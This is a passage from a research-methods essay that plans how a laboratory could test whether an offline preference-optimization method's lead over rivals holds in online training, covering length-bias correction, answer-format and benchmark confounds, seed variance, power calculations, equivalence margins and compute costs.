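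Longer responses often win in chat whether or not they are better. One way to allow for this is to fit the model

log-odds of winning = a + b · ln( length of the response / length of the opponent's response )

to the final comparisons. The win rate at equal length is then σ(a). Suppose that a policy wins 60% of the time with responses that are all 50% longer than its opponent's, and that b, estimated from a wider set of comparisons, is 0.5. The win rate at equal length is then about 55%. The laboratory should report both figures, since some of the extra length may be useful to readers.

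In mathematics, the main danger is a low limit on response length. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that low limits can cut off solutions and reduce accuracy, by amounts that depend on the model and the benchmark. All arms should have the same generous limit, and the results should include the share of responses that reach it.

The required answer format can distort the comparison even more. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 10.7% when only answers in the exact format counted, but 62.9% with a more flexible checker. After offline DPO, one run scored 16.5% with the strict checker and 42.9% with the flexible one, so DPO seemed to help by the first measure and do serious harm by the second. The laboratory can reduce this problem by briefly fine-tuning the starting model on the answer format before any arm begins.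 It should still report both scores and state in advance which one it will use to decide the result.

The test prompts should be new to every arm, unlike those in DeepMind's comparison, and if possible newer than the starting model. Old public tests can exaggerate progress. In standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model called LIMR scored 10.0 points above its base model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but 0.9 points below it on the 2025 problems.

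The same model can score differently on different machines. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on the 2024 problems differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. All final tests should therefore run on the same hardware and software. If training has to use several machines, the laboratory should spread each arm across them.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how much scores vary between seeds. Let SD be the standard deviation between repeated runs of one arm, and let δ be the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting δ at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per cell is about

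n = k · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (SD/δ)²

where k is the number of cells in the comparison. A gap compares two cells, and the interaction compares four because it is the difference between two gaps. Each cell's average has a variance of SD²/n, and the variances add up, which is why k appears in the formula. For differences of 2 points:

| Comparison | SD = 1 point | SD = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, k = 2 | 4 per cell, 8 runs | 16 per cell, 32 runs |
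| Interaction, k = 4 | 8 per cell, 32 runs | 32 per cell, 128 runs |

Testing whether a lead changes size therefore takes four times as many runs as testing for a gap of the same size. Halving the change you want to detect quadruples the number of runs again, so detecting a 1-point change in the lead takes 128 runs even with an SD of 1.

The formula slightly overstates power for small samples because it treats the SD as known. With an ordinary t-test, the chance of detecting a 2-point gap is about 65% with four runs per cell and almost 90% with six. The chance of detecting the interaction is about 78% with eight runs per cell and about 83% with nine.

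An SD of 1 point is plausible but far from certain. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports SDs of about 0.7 to 1.0 points over three seeds when training 7-billion-parameter models to write code with RL, and 0.5 or less for 32-billion-parameter models. In Li's corrected runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the SD varied much more by method, from 0.3 for IPO and 0.7 for DPO to 2.2 for both KTO and SimPO. These SDs were calculated with the usual formula for small samples.

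Noise can also depend on the metric. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed of a 35-billion-parameter model affected the results more than any data or recipe change tested. Yet the share of the model's reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three runs.

An SD estimated from three runs is very uncertain. If the estimate is 1 point, the true SD could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 points. The laboratory could therefore begin with four runs in each of the four main cells, pool them to estimate the SD, and then recalculate n. At that point it should look only at the SD, not at which method is ahead.

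Sampling answers during testing adds further noise. If one pass through the test has a standard deviation of SD_test, and the laboratory averages over p passes, the total is

SD² = SD_train² + SD_test²/p

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured an SD_test of 4.8 points for one model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME test. They recommend at least ten passes on tests this small. With ten passes and an SD_train of 1 point, the total variance is still 3.3 times the training variance, so the comparison needs 3.3 times as many training runs as it would without test noise. With a larger test, an SD_test of 2 points and 16 passes, it would need only a quarter more runs.

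### Deciding in advance what counts as transfer

If a lab finds no significant interaction, the lead may still have changed in a way the study was too small to detect. Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading non-significant results as evidence of no effect, and recommend reporting intervals instead.

To show that the lead carries over, the laboratory needs an equivalence margin, the largest change it would consider unimportant. With a margin of 2 points, the lead counts as unchanged if the whole 90% confidence interval for the interaction lies between −2 and 2. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a change below −2 and one against a change above 2.

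Suppose the estimated interaction is −0.6 and the SD is 1. With eight runs per cell, the 90% interval runs from about −1.8 to 0.6, inside the margin. With four, it runs from about −2.2 to 1.0, which extends outside the margin. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study shows that the lead carried over.

The number of runs per cell for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if the true interaction is zero, is about

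n = 4 · (1.645 + 1.28)² · (SD/m)²

where m is the margin. With an SD of 1 and a margin of 2, this gives nine runs per cell, or 36 in total, only slightly more than the 32 needed to detect a 2-point interaction. But if the true interaction is 1 point, the same 36 runs have only about a 44% chance of showing equivalence.

The margin should be smaller than the offline lead, or a complete reversal could count as transfer. For IPO's offline lead of 3.2 points, a margin of 2 points means that at least 1.2 points of the lead should remain online. The same margin would make no sense for a lead of 1 point.

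Before the final runs, the laboratory should publish a dated plan with rules such as these:

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| There is an offline lead to test | The 95% interval for IPO's offline lead is above zero |
| The ranking holds | The 95% interval for IPO's online lead is also above zero |
| The ranking reverses | The 95% interval for IPO's online lead is below zero |
| The lead keeps its size | The 90% interval for the interaction is between −2 and 2 |
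| A method has no gap | The 90% interval for its gap is between −2 and 2 |

Any other result is inconclusive. The plan should also name one main comparison, such as s = ∞ against s = 1 at the highest compute level, because the design allows dozens of comparisons and some would probably look significant by chance.

In the final stage, the laboratory could run nine seeds for each method with s = ∞ and s = 1, and four for every other arm. If each update takes 30 GPU-seconds, training would take about 2,300 GPU-hours for the final runs and 700 for tuning. At roughly $3 per GPU-hour, the price Li uses, training would cost about $9,000, and evaluation would add to that. If the SD were 2 points, the main comparison alone would need 140 runs instead of 36.

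### Cheaper versions

The simplest way to reduce compute is to run only the four main cells at the middle compute level. With nine seeds, this takes about 300 GPU-hours after tuning. The laboratory would learn whether the lead holds at that level, but not whether the curves cross at another level or what causes the gap.

Semi-online runs with s = 10 or s = 100 could replace the online runs (s = 1), because they let the system generate responses and train at the same time. But one method may tolerate old responses better than the other, which would change the lead that the test is meant to measure. A few runs of each method with s = 1 would reveal a large change in the lead but not a small one.

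Stopping weak settings early also saves compute. The laboratory could try 16 settings for 250 updates each, rerun the best four from the start for 1,000, and then rerun only the best one for 4,000. This takes 12,000 updates per arm instead of 64,000, but it discards settings that start slowly and finish well. Abandoning a whole arm this way is much riskier, because online training can overtake offline training late in a run, as it did in the summarisation experiments of Guo and colleagues.

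Stopping the whole study early requires a stricter significance threshold. If the laboratory tests for a difference halfway through and again at the end, each time at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false positive rises to about 8%. Using a threshold of 2.9% for both tests keeps that overall chance at 5%.

Finally, the laboratory could run the full design on a small model and then train the four main cells once at full size. The SD would have to come from elsewhere, because it can't be estimated from one run per cell. The 95% interval for the interaction would extend almost 4 points either way if the SD were 1 point, and about 2 if it were 0.5 points, which is close to the value reported for the 32-billion-parameter coding models. This check could therefore reveal a large reversal, like the one Li saw for SimPO between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but it couldn't show that a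 3-point lead had stayed the same size.
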